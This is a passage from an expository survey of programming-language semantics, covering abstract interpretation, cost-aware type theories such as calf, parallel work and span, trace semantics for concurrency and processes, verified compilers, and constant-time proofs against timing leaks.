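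Operations that inspect code can make a program's result depend on the order of evaluation. Suppose an operation counts the symbols in `box u`, where u is a variable that stands for code. If the operation runs right away, it finds one symbol. If the code 2 + 3 replaces u first, it finds three. The language would then have to treat 1 and 3 as equal. Kavvos therefore limits these operations to closed programs, which have no variables left to fill in. With this restriction, the order of evaluation doesn't affect the result, even though the language also includes the second recursion theorem. The theorem appears as a typing rule that produces an A from any function that turns code for an A into an A. Replacing "code for" with "provable" gives Löb's rule in logic.

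### Analysis depends on how the code is written

Programs that read other programs are in everyday use as compilers and bug-finders. By Rice's theorem, an analyzer that always finishes can't be exactly right about every program's behavior. *Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, deals with this by calculating with approximations that may include too much but never leave out a possible value. Interval analysis, for example, replaces each number by a range. Its rule for subtraction is

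$$[a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\;b-c].$$

If x lies between 0 and 10, the rule gives x − x the range [−10, 10] because it treats the two occurrences of x as if they could differ. It gives the constant 0 the range [0, 0]. Both expressions always evaluate to zero, but the analysis gives them different ranges because they are written differently.

A cleverer analyzer could treat x − x as a whole. Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues (2020), in *Abstract Extensionality*, assume the best possible approximation for every single expression and show that the problem comes back when commands are combined. They compare these three programs:

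| Program | Final value of x | Range from interval analysis |
|---|---|---|
| `x := 10; while x > 0 do x := x − 1` | 0 | [0, 0] |
| `x := 10; while x > 1 do x := x − 2` | 0 | [0, 1] |
| `x := −9; while x < 0 do x := x + 2` | 1 | [0, 1] |

In the program that counts down by two, x takes the values 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 at the start of the loop. The analysis merges them into the range [0, 10], which also contains the odd numbers. The loop ends when x is at most 1, so the final range is [0, 1]. Counting down by one also gives [0, 10] at the start of the loop, but that loop ends only when x is at most 0, so the final range contains only 0. The analysis gives different results for the first two programs even though they compute the same function. It gives the same result for the last two, which compute different functions.

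Could a better choice of approximation make the results depend only on the function? Bruni and colleagues prove that only two trivial choices do. One approximates nothing, so it gives exact answers that no program could compute in general, and the other gives every program the same useless answer. For the approximations in common use, the proof shows how to rewrite any program so that its function stays the same but the analysis gets worse. Their example starts from `x := x + 1` and adds a branch that can never run:

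```
if x = 1 or x = 3 then
    if x ≠ 1 and x ≠ 3 then (y := 2; x := 0)
    else x := x + 1
else x := x + 1
```

Suppose x starts as 1 or 3 and y starts as 0. Interval analysis represents the two possible values of x as [1, 3], which also contains 2. The range is the same after the first test, so the analysis treats the impossible branch as reachable with x = 2. It computes final ranges of [0, 4] for x and [0, 2] for y. For the original program, it computes [2, 4] for x and [0, 0] for y.

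Every computable function has programs that defeat a given analyzer, so programmers can use this construction to protect their code from reverse engineering. But Bruni and colleagues prove that for infinitely many kinds of approximation, no computable transformation can rewrite every program into an equivalent one that the analysis handles without losing precision. Such a transformation would make the halting problem decidable.

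*The Best of Abstract Interpretations* (Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2025) gives a logic for proving that the analysis of an individual program produces the best result its approximation allows. The range [0, 0] for counting down by one is the best possible, but the range [0, 1] for counting down by two isn't, because intervals can represent the exact answer and the analysis doesn't find it.

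## How can a program's meaning include what it costs to run?

A programmer might want a function cost(M) that returns the number of steps needed to evaluate an expression M. No such function can exist in an extensional language. Suppose `true` takes no steps and `not false` takes one. The two expressions are equal, and a function must give equal results for equal arguments, so cost(`true`) = cost(`not false`), which means 0 = 1. In *A cost-aware logical framework*, Niu, Sterling and colleagues (2021) give this as the reason it is hard to prove facts about a program's cost inside the same language used to prove facts about its output. The `quote` operation fails for the same reason, since it gives different results for 2 and 1 + 1.

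The remedy is to include the cost in what the program returns. Then `not false` means "true, after one step" and `true` means "true, after no steps". These meanings differ, so they can have different costs without contradiction.

### A counter next to the result

In the simplest version, a computation that returns a value of type A denotes a pair (c, a), where c is the accumulated cost and a is the result. Three operations build such pairs:

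$$\mathrm{ret}(a)=(0,a),\qquad \mathrm{step}^c(d,a)=(c+d,\,a),$$

$$\mathrm{bind}((c,a);f)=(c+d,\,b)\ \text{ where } f(a)=(d,b).$$

The first returns a value free of charge, the second adds c to the bill, and the third runs one computation, passes its result to the next, and adds up the two costs. This structure is the *cost monad*. Costs are usually whole numbers, but anything with a zero and an associative addition will do. Three laws follow from the definitions:

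$$\mathrm{step}^0(M)=M,\qquad \mathrm{step}^c(\mathrm{step}^d(M))=\mathrm{step}^{c+d}(M),$$

$$\mathrm{bind}(\mathrm{step}^c(M);f)=\mathrm{step}^c(\mathrm{bind}(M;f)).$$

The last law implies that the cost of a computation includes the cost of its first part. The semantics is therefore compositional in cost as well as in output. A program still denotes a function, but cost is now part of what the program computes rather than how it computes it. The function maps each input to a pair of an output and a cost, and two programs have the same meaning if they give the same pair for every input.

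### Sorting four numbers

To compare the two sorts, we charge one step per comparison and nothing for anything else. Grodin, Sterling and colleagues (2023), in *Decalf*, write insertion sort so that it first sorts everything after the first number and then inserts that number, comparing it with the sorted numbers from the small end until it finds one at least as large. On [4, 3, 2, 1], it starts from the sorted list [1]. Inserting 2 takes one comparison, so sorting [2, 1] gives step¹(ret [1, 2]). Inserting 3 into [1, 2] takes two more, and the laws combine the charges:

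$$\mathrm{bind}(\mathrm{step}^1(\mathrm{ret}\,[1,2]);\ \mathrm{insert}\ 3)=\mathrm{step}^1(\mathrm{step}^2(\mathrm{ret}\,[1,2,3]))=\mathrm{step}^3(\mathrm{ret}\,[1,2,3]).$$

Inserting 4 takes another three comparisons, so the result is step⁶(ret [1, 2, 3, 4]). On [1, 2, 3, 4], every insertion stops after one comparison, so the total is 3.

Merge sort splits [4, 3, 2, 1] into [4, 3] and [2, 1] and sorts each with one comparison. To merge [3, 4] with [1, 2], it compares 3 with 1 and 3 with 2, which empties the second list, so it makes 4 comparisons in total. It also makes 4 on [1, 2, 3, 4], where the merge compares 1 with 3 and 2 with 3. So the two sorts have different meanings, and neither always makes fewer comparisons. A version of merge sort that splits a list by dealing its members alternately into two piles makes 5 comparisons on each of these lists, so its meaning differs from that of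 the first version.

### The cost of a function is a function

The cost of a function is a function of its argument rather than a single number, because a sort makes no comparisons until it is called, and the cost of a call depends on the list. For higher-order functions, the argument is itself a function with a cost. For example, if twice(f)(x) = f(f(x)) and f doubles its argument at a cost equal to that argument, then twice(f)(3) costs 3 for the first call and 6 for the second, 9 in total. Calculating this total requires f's output as well as its cost, because the second call's cost depends on the first call's output.

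Another example from Grodin, Sterling and colleagues is `map`, which applies a function f to every member of a list. If each call of f costs at most c, `map` costs at most c times the length of the list. If we know nothing about f, no description of the cost of `map` is better than `map` itself.

To keep track of this, cost semantics often uses *call-by-push-value*, a calculus due to Paul Blain Levy that separates values, which are finished data and cost nothing, from computations, which may cost something. If A is a type of values, F(A) is the type of computations that return one. Functions count as computations, and a further law makes charging a function the same as charging every call of it:

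$$\mathrm{step}^c(\lambda x.M)=\lambda x.\,\mathrm{step}^c(M).$$

There are other ways to give costs to the λ-calculus. In *A Compositional Cost Model for the λ-calculus*, Laird (2021) derives one from game semantics.

### Work and span

When a program can do several things at once, one number isn't enough even for a single run. Blelloch and Greiner (1994), in *A Parallel Complexity Model for Functional Languages*, count two. The *work* is the total number of operations. The *span* (they call it "steps") is the time the program would take if all independent parts ran simultaneously. Their *profiling semantics* is an operational semantics whose rules give an expression's work and span along with its value. To evaluate an application e₁ e₂, it evaluates e₁ and e₂ in parallel and then runs the body of the function. If these three parts have work w₁, w₂, w₃ and span s₁, s₂, s₃, the rule is

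$$w=w_1+w_2+w_3+2,\qquad s=\max(s_1,s_2)+s_3+2.$$

Work adds up, but of two parallel parts only the slower one contributes to the span. (The 2 is bookkeeping for the application itself.)

Merge sort can sort the two halves of [4, 3, 2, 1] at the same time, so its span is 1 + 2 = 3 if we again count only comparisons. Insertion sort has to finish each insertion before it begins the next.

| | Work on [4,3,2,1] | Span | Work on [1,2,3,4] | Span |
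|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Merge sort | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The rules don't mention processors, but Blelloch and Greiner prove that the two numbers predict running times on several parallel machines. For example, on an idealized machine with p processors and a shared memory, a program runs in time at most proportional to w/p + s log p if the number of variable names in the program is fixed. The data structure also limits how much parallelism can help. Walking through a list of n items takes at least n steps, so parallelism can't make sorting a list faster than that. If the items are in a balanced tree, Blelloch and Greiner can sort them with work proportional to n log n and span proportional to log² n.

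Their semantics is call-by-value. They avoided call-by-name and its relatives because implementers can delay an argument in several ways (recomputing it at each use, storing its value after the first use, or starting on it early in case it is needed). These methods all produce the same outputs but require different amounts of computation.

### Extracting recurrences

Students of algorithms learn to find costs by writing down a recurrence and solving it. In the worst case, inserting a number into a sorted list of length n takes n comparisons, so the worst-case cost T of insertion sort satisfies

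$$T(0)=0,\qquad T(n+1)=T(n)+n,$$

and the solution is T(n) = n(n − 1)/2, which is 6 for four numbers. The step from program to recurrence is usually informal. *Recurrence extraction* replaces it with a translation that one can prove correct, and *Denotational semantics as a foundation for cost recurrence extraction for functional languages* describes the goal as putting the informal method on a firm mathematical footing.

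In 2019 Kavvos, Edward Morehouse, Daniel Licata and Norman Danner did this for a language with higher-order functions and general recursion. Their method translates a program into call-by-push-value, extracts a second program that computes costs, and interprets it as a recurrence over the sizes of the inputs. A bounding theorem guarantees that the recurrence gives an upper bound on the true cost. The theorem is about the languages themselves, so a programmer can't use it as a step in a proof written inside one of them.

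### A switch that turns cost off

Niu and colleagues designed calf, short for "cost-aware logical framework", to express programs, their costs and proofs about both in a single language. It is a dependent type theory, a language in which types can express mathematical statements and a program of such a type is a proof of the statement. Calf has the step operation and the laws above. "M has cost c" is a statement in calf, and proving it means finding a value a such that M = stepᶜ(ret(a)). There is still no function from computations to their costs.

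One drawback of plain pairs of costs and results is that a program can read the counter. A programmer could write a function that takes the pair (c, a) and returns true if c is even, so that its output depends on how its argument was computed. Niu and colleagues therefore keep the type F(A) abstract, so that a program can add to the counter but cannot read or reset it.

The other drawback is that the two sorts are now different functions, and there is no obvious way to state that they sort alike. Calf solves this with a special proposition, the *extensional phase*, which we can write as E. The language has no proof of E and no refutation of it. It has one axiom about E:

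$$\text{if } E, \text{ then } \mathrm{step}^c(M)=M.$$

So E works as a switch. Anyone who assumes it is reasoning in an ordinary extensional language where cost has vanished. Writing ○A for "A, assuming E", one can prove

$$\bigcirc(\mathrm{insertionSort}=\mathrm{mergeSort}).$$

For every list l, insertion sort equals stepᶜ(ret(sort l)) for some number c, and merge sort equals stepᵈ(ret(sort l)) for some number d, where "sort" is the mathematical function that both compute. Under the assumption E, both steps disappear and leave ret(sort l), so the two programs agree on every list and are equal as functions.

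Without the assumption, the equation would imply that step³(ret [1, 2, 3, 4]) = step⁴(ret [1, 2, 3, 4]), because those are the results of the two sorts on a list already in order. Niu and colleagues show that calf can't prove such an equation. They construct a model in which each type consists of two sets and a map from the upper set to the lower one. For sorted lists, the upper set contains pairs such as (6, [1, 2, 3, 4]) and (4, [1, 2, 3, 4]), and the lower set contains plain lists. The map removes the cost, so it sends both pairs to the same list. Assuming E amounts to looking only at the lower set. Calf can't refute the equation between the sorts either, since the equation is true under E.

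Earlier attempts to add intension to type theory mostly removed equations. With Kavvos's □A, for example, one may not replace an expression inside `box` with an equal one. Niu and colleagues point out that this is awkward in a dependent type theory, which constantly relies on such replacements. In calf, equal programs can replace each other everywhere, and the extra equations of the extensional view can be used when needed.

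### Output cannot depend on cost

The switch also gives a short proof that costs never affect outputs. Let f be any function that takes a computation and returns something purely extensional, that is, something of a type ○B. Then for every cost c and computation M,

$$f(\mathrm{step}^c(M))=f(M).$$

An element of ○B is available only under the assumption E. Under that assumption stepᶜ(M) and M are equal, so f must give the same result for both. Niu and colleagues call this property *noninterference*, a term from computer security, where it means that secret data do not affect public data. A program in calf has no clock to read, unlike a program on a real machine, where attackers can also learn secrets from how long a computation takes.

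Costs may depend on outputs, as they did for twice(f)(3), even though outputs don't depend on costs. If a program branches on a computed number and sorts a list in only one branch, its cost depends on that number.

### What people have proved in calf

Niu and colleagues checked three case studies in the proof assistant Agda. The first is Euclid's algorithm, which replaces (x, y) by (y, x mod y) until the second number is 0. They define its cost as the number of mod operations and prove that this number is at most one more than the largest i for which the i-th Fibonacci number is no greater than x. For gcd(8, 13), the bound is 7 and the algorithm uses 6. Since the Fibonacci numbers grow exponentially, the number of operations grows at most logarithmically with x.

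The language calf accepts a recursive program only if its form shows that it ends, and the form of Euclid's algorithm doesn't show this. The program therefore takes an extra number as fuel and uses one unit per recursive call. The amount of fuel comes from the recurrence for the algorithm's cost, so the cost analysis also supplies the proof that the program ends. Computing this amount doesn't add to the program's cost in calf.

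The second study is about a queue, a line in which items join at the back and leave at the front. A *batched queue* stores it as two lists. New items go onto the back list and items leave from the front list. When the front list is empty, the program reverses the back list and moves it to the front. The cost here is the number of list cells visited. Joining visits none, and leaving visits one unless a reversal is due. After three items have joined an empty queue, the first departure visits four cells and the next two visit one each.

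A bound of one plus the length of the back list for every departure would be correct but far too pessimistic over a long sequence. *Amortized analysis* spreads the expensive operations over the cheap ones. Define the *potential* Φ of a queue as the length of its front list plus twice the length of its back list. If an operation f has true cost c(q) on a queue q, we may charge an amortized cost a(q) instead, as long as

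$$c(q)+\Phi(f(q))\le \Phi(q)+a(q).$$

Charging 2 for joining the queue and 0 for leaving is enough here. In the example, the first departure lowers the potential from 6 to 2, which offsets the 4 cells visited. By adding up these inequalities, Niu and colleagues prove that n operations on an initially empty queue cost at most 2n in total.

The third study covers parallel sorting. Each cost is now a pair of work and span, and a new operation runs two computations side by side, adding the work and taking the maximum of the spans. The verified upper bounds, again in comparisons, come out as follows for a million numbers:

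| | Work at most | Span at most |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| Merge sort, halves in parallel | 20 million | about 2 million |
| Merge sort, merging in parallel too | 400 million | 8,000 |

Sorting the halves in parallel gives only a limited speedup, because the last merge still has to go through all the numbers one after another. Merging in parallel removes that bottleneck but raises the bound on the work.

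Unlike these programs, randomized quicksort can have different costs on the same input. It picks a number at random, splits the rest into smaller and larger ones, and sorts the two parts in the same way. On four different numbers it makes four, five or six comparisons, depending on which numbers it picks, so no function from lists to numbers gives its cost. Grodin, Sterling and colleagues therefore use a program as the bound. They write M ≤ N if M and N have the same behavior and M's cost is no higher, and prove that quicksort ≤ λl. stepᵏ(ret(sort l)), where k is the square of the length of l. If we ignore cost, ≤ becomes equality, so the inequality also proves that quicksort sorts correctly.

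### Is the count honest?

Someone has to put the steps into the program. If a programmer forgets to count a comparison, calf can prove a cost bound that is too low. For a denotational semantics without cost, the usual check is *computational adequacy*, introduced by Gordon Plotkin in 1977, which means that if a complete program denotes a simple value such as true, then running it by the operational rules produces true. *A metalanguage for cost-aware denotational semantics* (Niu and Harper, 2022) proves a version with cost, in which a program that denotes stepᶜ(ret(true)) produces true at cost c when run. The proof covers the simply typed λ-calculus and a small imperative language with `while` loops, and it defines both the denotational and operational semantics inside extensions of calf. Plotkin's kind of adequacy then follows by assuming E. *Cost-sensitive Computational Adequacy of Higher-order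 Recursion in Synthetic Domain Theory* (Niu, Sterling and Harper, 2024) extends the result to unrestricted recursion on higher-order functions.

Niu and colleagues conjectured that calf's equations are strong enough to determine every cost, and Li and Harper (2025) proved it in *Canonicity for Cost-Aware Logical Framework via Synthetic Tait Computability*. If a computation of a number has no free variables, it equals stepᶜ(ret(n)) for some cost c and number n. Li and Harper first had to remove one of the original types, a kind of pair, because a program could charge c steps to such a pair and then take out its first member as a value with no cost, which made the charge disappear.

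### Hiding more than the cost

The switch can hide other private matters too. A queue can be stored as a front list and a back list, with the newest item first in the back list. A queue that holds 1, 2 and 3 may then be stored as [1] and [3, 2], or as [1, 2, 3] and an empty list, and its user shouldn't have to care which. An *abstraction function* sends each pair of lists to the single list it stands for, which is [1, 2, 3] in both cases. In *Abstraction Functions as Types*, Grodin, Li and Harper (2025) show that every type in their version of calf consists of a private part, a public part and an abstraction function from one to the other. When the switch is on, only the public part remains, and the two queues become equal. They prove that replacing any implementation with another that has the same public behavior doesn't change the behavior of the programs that use it. The private part includes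 cost and also choices of data structure that a numerical cost might not reflect.

In *Potential Functions as Types*, Grodin, Chu and colleagues (2026) give the abstraction function a cost equal to the potential. For the batched queue, it maps an empty front list and the back list [3, 2, 1] to step⁶(ret [1, 2, 3]), where 6 is the potential. The condition for amortized costs is then that performing a departure on the real queue and abstracting the result never costs more than abstracting first and performing the departure on the single list. In this example, both orders cost 6. The real departure costs 4 and abstracting its result costs 2, while abstracting first costs 6 and the departure on the single list costs 0. Users of the queue can therefore rely on the simple amortized costs without knowing when the reversals happen.

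The potential can also be stored with the data as credits. Each new item brings two credits, one spent when it moves to the front list and one when it leaves. Programs may discard credits but may not copy them. Grodin, Chu and colleagues define Giralf, a language whose types track credits. They also adapt an algorithm that, for a limited class of programs, automatically finds the necessary credits and a proof of the resulting bound.

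### What the number leaves out

All of these costs depend on a *cost model*, a choice of which operations to count and how much weight to give each. In *A Cost-Aware Logical Framework*, the published version of the calf paper, Niu, Sterling and colleagues (2022) distinguish models that count every step of a language's operational semantics from models designed for one kind of algorithm. They prefer the second kind for analyzing algorithms, and point out that operational rules don't identify which steps belong to "a comparison" or "the insertion of an edge into a graph". Adequacy theorems apply only to the first kind.

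The choice of what to count affects which programs are equal. If we counted only multiplications, both sorting programs would have zero cost, and we could prove them equal in calf with the switch off. If we counted only comparisons, a program that sorts by counting how often each number occurs would have zero cost, however long it ran. So in calf we have to decide what to count before we can determine whether two programs differ in how they compute.

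Even a suitable cost model may give two different algorithms the same meaning. Selection sort scans the list for the smallest number, puts it first, and repeats this with the rest. Bubble sort goes through the list swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order, which carries the largest number to the end, and repeats this with the rest. In their basic versions, both make n(n − 1)/2 comparisons on every list of length n. If each comparison counts as one step, they have the same cost and output on every input, so they have the same meaning and are provably equal in calf without assuming E. Yet on [4, 3, 2, 1], selection sort begins by comparing 4 with 3, 3 with 2, and 2 with 1, while bubble sort begins by comparing 4 with 3, 4 with 2, and 4 with 1.

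## How can a program's meaning include the steps of its run?

Selection sort and bubble sort make the same number of comparisons, but different ones. A semantics can distinguish them by listing the comparisons in order instead of counting them. These lists fit the cost monad, with the empty list as zero and concatenation as addition.

The general form of this idea is a *transition system*, a set of states with transitions between them. For a program, a state might contain the values of the variables and the current position in the program's text, and a transition is one step of execution. A transition's label describes what an observer sees of the step, and steps that can't be observed have no label. A *trace* is the sequence of labels along one run, and a trace semantics defines a program's meaning as the set of its possible traces.

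Whether two programs have the same meaning then depends on which steps get labels. If every label contains the whole state of the machine, adding an idle step changes the trace. If only comparisons get labels, a merge sort that sorts the left half first has different traces from one that sorts the right half first, though many programmers would call them the same algorithm. If only the input and the final output get labels, all correct sorting programs have the same traces, and a program's meaning is again just its input-output function.

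In 1958, Yu. I. Yanov gave an early definition of program equivalence based on the steps of a run. His schemes are flowcharts whose operations are bare names, such as A and B, and two schemes are equivalent if they can execute the same sequences of operations. This relation is finer than equality of input-output functions. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Algorithms, equivalence of*, it is decidable, whereas no method can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function.

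### When another program interferes

For a program that runs alone, a semanticist can choose the visible steps to suit the purpose. Interaction with other programs takes away some of this freedom. Compare `x := x + 1; x := x + 1` with `x := x + 2`. Run alone, they compute the same function from states to states. Now let x start at 0, and let another thread (a program running at the same time on the same memory) execute `x := 10` at some point. If each assignment is indivisible, the possible final values are:

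| When the other thread sets x to 10 | Adding one twice | Adding two |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 12 | 12 |
| Between the two steps | 11 | (no such moment) |
| After the last step | 10 | 10 |

Only the first program can end at 11. The intermediate value, which the usual denotational semantics leaves out, now affects the program's result. A compositional semantics for parallel programs must therefore give the two commands different meanings.

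The possible results also depend on assignments being indivisible. If a machine reads x, adds, and then writes the sum, the other thread can act between the read and the write. Both programs can then also end at 2, because the later write erases the 10.

### Brookes's traces

Brookes (1993), in *Full Abstraction for a Shared Variable Parallel Language*, solved this problem with traces that leave gaps for other threads. A *transition trace* is a finite sequence of pairs of states,

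$$(s_0,s_0')(s_1,s_1')\cdots(s_k,s_k').$$

In each pair, the command takes the memory from the first state to the second in some finite number of steps, possibly none. Between pairs, other threads may change the memory in any way. If we write a state as the value of x, one trace of `x := x + 1; x := x + 1` is (0, 1)(10, 11). The command `x := x + 2` does not have this trace, because it changes x only once. Its traces include (0, 2), (0, 0)(10, 12) and (0, 2)(10, 10).

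Two rules keep the traces from recording too much. *Stuttering* allows a pair (s, s), in which nothing happens, to be added anywhere. *Mumbling* merges two neighboring pairs when the first ends where the second begins, so (0, 1)(1, 2) also yields (0, 2). To get the traces of two commands in parallel, one interleaves a trace of each in every possible way and applies the two rules. For example, `x := 10` has the trace (1, 10), and interleaving gives

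$$(0,1)(1,10)(10,11)\;\longrightarrow\;(0,11).$$

The single pair (0, 11) describes a complete run of the parallel program without outside interference, and it contains the surprising result 11.

An earlier model by Matthew Hennessy and Gordon Plotkin recorded each indivisible step. It therefore distinguished `skip`, which does nothing, from `skip; skip`, although no surrounding program in the language can detect the difference. Stuttering and mumbling make these two programs equal. But `x := 0` and `x := 0; x := 0` correctly remain different. Suppose x starts at 1 and another thread waits until x is 0 and then sets it to 1. The single assignment leaves x at 1, while the double one may set it back to 0.

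Brookes proved that this semantics is fully abstract for the results of runs that end. One direction follows from compositionality, since commands with the same traces give any larger program the same traces. For the other, suppose that a command C has a trace that C′ lacks. The language's instruction `await B then D` waits until condition B holds and then executes D in one indivisible step. With it, one can write a thread that makes exactly the state changes between the trace's steps. The thread waits for state s₀′ and changes it to s₁, then waits for s₁′ and changes it to s₂, and so on. In parallel with this thread, C can get from s₀ to the final state sₖ′, but C′ can't. For the trace (0, 1)(10, 11), the thread is `await x = 1 then x := 10`. Beside a command that adds two to x, this thread waits forever, because x goes from 0 to 2 without ever being 1.

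The traces also show which replacements are safe. By mumbling, every trace of `x := x + 2` is also a trace of the two separate additions, so a compiler can replace the two additions with one without adding new results, whatever the other threads do. The opposite replacement is unsafe because it adds the result 11.

The proof relies heavily on `await`, which can test and change the whole memory at once. Svyatlovskiy, Mermelstein and Lahav (2024), in *Compositional Semantics for Shared-Variable Concurrency (Extended Version)*, point out that this is unrealistic, since all other threads would have to stop while, say, a hundred variables changed together. Without `await`, some commands with different meanings in Brookes's semantics behave the same in every surrounding program. Their alternative records only writes to single variables, by the command or by its environment, and then applies four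 rules that add or hide writes. It is fully abstract if the language has an instruction that waits until the whole memory is in a given state but doesn't change the memory. For the language without that instruction, they proved full abstraction when the command to be replaced has no loops, and they found a complicated counterexample with loops. The right amount of detail in a trace therefore depends on which instructions other threads can use.

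Their model assumes that every read returns the latest write. In *A Brookes-Style Denotational Semantics for Release/Acquire Concurrency*, Dvir, Kammar and Lahav adapt Brookes's traces to a weaker kind of memory, in which a thread may read an outdated value.

### Processes and their events

A final state is the wrong thing to look for in much of the software people use. Abramsky gives communication protocols, operating systems and browsers as examples of programs whose purpose is to exhibit some behavior rather than to compute a function. For such programs, Hoare (1985), in *Communicating Sequential Processes*, drops the memory from the picture and keeps only events. The book asks the reader to imagine an observer with a notebook who writes down the name of each event as it occurs. A simple vending machine that has served one customer and taken the next one's money has the trace ⟨coin, choc,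 coin⟩. (Game semantics also works with sequences of events, each belonging either to the program or to its environment.)

The set of a process's traces always contains the empty trace ⟨⟩, because the notebook is blank at first. It also contains every initial part of any trace in it. Hoare makes the choice of visible events explicit with an operation called concealment. A noisy vending machine also has the events clink and clunk. If we conceal these, as if putting the machine in a soundproof box, it becomes equal to the quiet machine.

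Now consider two machines that sell drinks. The first takes a coin and then offers the customer tea or coffee. The second chooses the drink itself at the moment it takes the coin, and then offers only that one. Both have exactly the same traces:

$$\langle\rangle,\quad \langle \text{coin}\rangle,\quad \langle \text{coin},\text{tea}\rangle,\quad \langle \text{coin},\text{coffee}\rangle.$$

A customer who accepts only tea always gets it from the first machine. The second may have already selected coffee, in which case machine and customer wait forever, which is called *deadlock*. A trace records the actions a machine may perform but omits those it may refuse. In *A Theory of Communicating Sequential Processes*, Brookes, Hoare and Roscoe (1984) conclude that traces suffice for proving that nothing bad happens but can't establish the absence of deadlock.

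Brookes and colleagues solve this by identifying a process with the set of its failures. A *failure* is a pair of a trace and a finite set of events that the process may refuse after that trace, even if the environment offers all of them. The pair (⟨coin⟩, {tea}) is a failure of the second machine but not of the first.

### Bisimulation and the equivalences below it

Robin Milner and David Park took a different approach around 1980 and compared states directly. A *bisimulation* is a relation R between the states of two transition systems such that, whenever p R q,

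$$\text{if } p\xrightarrow{a}p' \text{, then } q\xrightarrow{a}q' \text{ for some } q' \text{ with } p'\,R\,q',$$

and the same holds with the roles of p and q exchanged. Two processes are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation relates their initial states. The drink machines are not. After the coin, the first machine is in a state that allows both tea and coffee. The second can reply to the coin only by moving to a state that allows tea or to one that allows coffee, and neither can match both drinks.

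Bisimulation distinguishes more than failures do. Suppose both machines choose the drink themselves, and a cup drops between the coin and the drink. One machine chooses when it takes the coin, and the other when it drops the cup. They have the same traces and the same refusals, since after the coin both allow only the cup, and after the cup both may refuse tea or may refuse coffee. They are equal by Hoare's laws, because the timing of a hidden choice makes no difference to a customer. But they aren't bisimilar, because after the coin the second machine can still serve either drink, while the first can serve only one.

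One way for an observer to test whether the machine has already chosen a drink is to copy it just after the coin goes in and run the copies many times. If some copies serve tea and others coffee, the machine had not yet chosen. Bisimulation therefore fits an observer powerful enough to copy the machine partway through a run, while failures fit an ordinary customer.

Rob van Glabbeek's *The Linear Time -- Branching Time Spectrum I* orders these possibilities by how finely they distinguish processes. Trace equivalence is at the coarse end, bisimulation is at the fine end, and failures are among those in between. For processes with finitely many possible next steps in each state, van Glabbeek finds fifteen different semantics and explains them by experiments in which an observer presses buttons on a machine. The order is only partial, because in some pairs each semantics makes distinctions that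 the other misses.

Abramsky notes that researchers have proposed hundreds of process calculi, equivalences and logics, but have not agreed on any of them the way they agree about computable functions.

The fifteen equivalences agree on deterministic processes, in which each state has at most one transition with a given label, because deterministic processes with the same traces are bisimilar. To see this, relate two states whenever they have the same traces. Suppose p and q are related, and p can do a and become p′. Then a is also a trace of q, so q can do a and become some q′. Since p′ and q′ are the only states that p and q can reach by doing a, their traces are what follows a in the traces of p and q. Those are the same for both, so p′ and q′ are related too. For an ordinary sorting program, then, one still has to choose a label for every step, but after that one needn't choose among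 the equivalences.

### Compilers that preserve traces

Compiler writers have to make that choice in order to say what a correct compiler is. A compiler translates a program into machine code and usually changes its steps along the way, so it can't preserve them all. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, describes the main part of CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The theorem is about observable behaviors. A behavior says whether the program terminates, runs forever or "goes wrong" (for example, by dividing by zero), and includes the trace of its input and output operations. For a source program S that can't go wrong and its compiled version C, the theorem states that

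$$\text{if } C \text{ can have behavior } B, \text{ then } S \text{ can have behavior } B.$$

Requiring the converse would be too strict, because C lets the compiler make some choices, such as the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression. The restriction to programs that can't go wrong leaves room for optimization. For example, if a program divides by zero and never uses the result, the compiler may delete the division, and the compiled program then runs normally.

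Leroy first proves the other direction of the theorem, that the compiled program can have every behavior of the source program. This is easier because the proof can follow the source program's run step by step. The compiled program is deterministic, so it has only one behavior in a given environment, and that behavior must be one the source allows.

Correctness theorems for verified compilers differ in how much of a program's trace must be preserved. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022) gives a version of CompCert's theorem that also covers programs that go wrong, and requires the compiled program to still produce the events before the error. CakeML, another verified compiler, allows compiled programs to run out of memory, an event that never occurs in source traces. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) explains that CakeML's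 theorem therefore requires the traces to agree only up to that point.

None of these theorems is about running time. CompCert's theorem would still hold if the compiler replaced insertion sort with merge sort, or added a million idle steps to every loop, since neither change affects the external events. Most programmers want this kind of guarantee because it lets the compiler look for a faster way to get the same results, but it is a problem when the way a program runs reveals secret data.

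### Two password checks

Meusel (2026), in *Trust the Math, Fear the Compiler*, compares two programs that check a password. One compares the typed password with the stored password character by character and stops at the first difference. The other continues to the end and records whether it has found a difference. Both programs return the same answer for every pair of passwords.

In Meusel's illustration, the stored password is "fosdem26". The first program takes one millisecond to reject each of the guesses "a" to "e" but two milliseconds to reject "f", so an attacker learns the first letter and can move on to the second. If each character is a lowercase letter or a digit, the attacker needs at most 8 × 36 = 288 guesses to find all eight. An attacker who learned only whether a whole password was right could need up to 2.8 trillion.

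The second program should prevent this, but the GCC compiler (version 15.2, with strong optimization) turns it into machine code that leaves the loop as soon as it finds a difference. This compilation is correct by the standard of external events. To keep the intended steps, the programmer has to hide from the compiler what the code computes. Meusel does this by replacing the truth values with integers and passing them through an empty piece of assembly code, which the compiler can't analyze. The maintainers of Botan, the cryptographic library that Meusel works on, also test for such leaks every night. They mark secret data as uninitialized memory, so that a standard debugging tool warns them whenever a branch depends on it.

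### Leakage traces

To prove that a program doesn't leak, one can put the leaks into its trace. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, use a *leakage trace* that records the address of every memory access and the outcome of every branch, but not the values that the program reads or writes. Let L(u, s) be the leakage trace of a deterministic program with public input u and secret input s. The program is *constant-time* if

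$$L(u,s)=L(u,s')\quad\text{for all } u,\,s,\,s'.$$

A constant-time program's running time may still vary with public inputs, such as the length of a message. A program that swaps the contents of two memory locations always reads both addresses and then writes both, so its trace is the same whatever values the locations hold. The early-exit password check isn't constant-time, because its trace gets longer with each correct character at the start of the guess.

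An equivalent definition requires a single function f such that L(u, s) = f(u) for every u and s. Conoly and colleagues prefer this form because it describes one run at a time instead of comparing two. The function f must be chosen before s, because otherwise f could be the function that always returns the secret.

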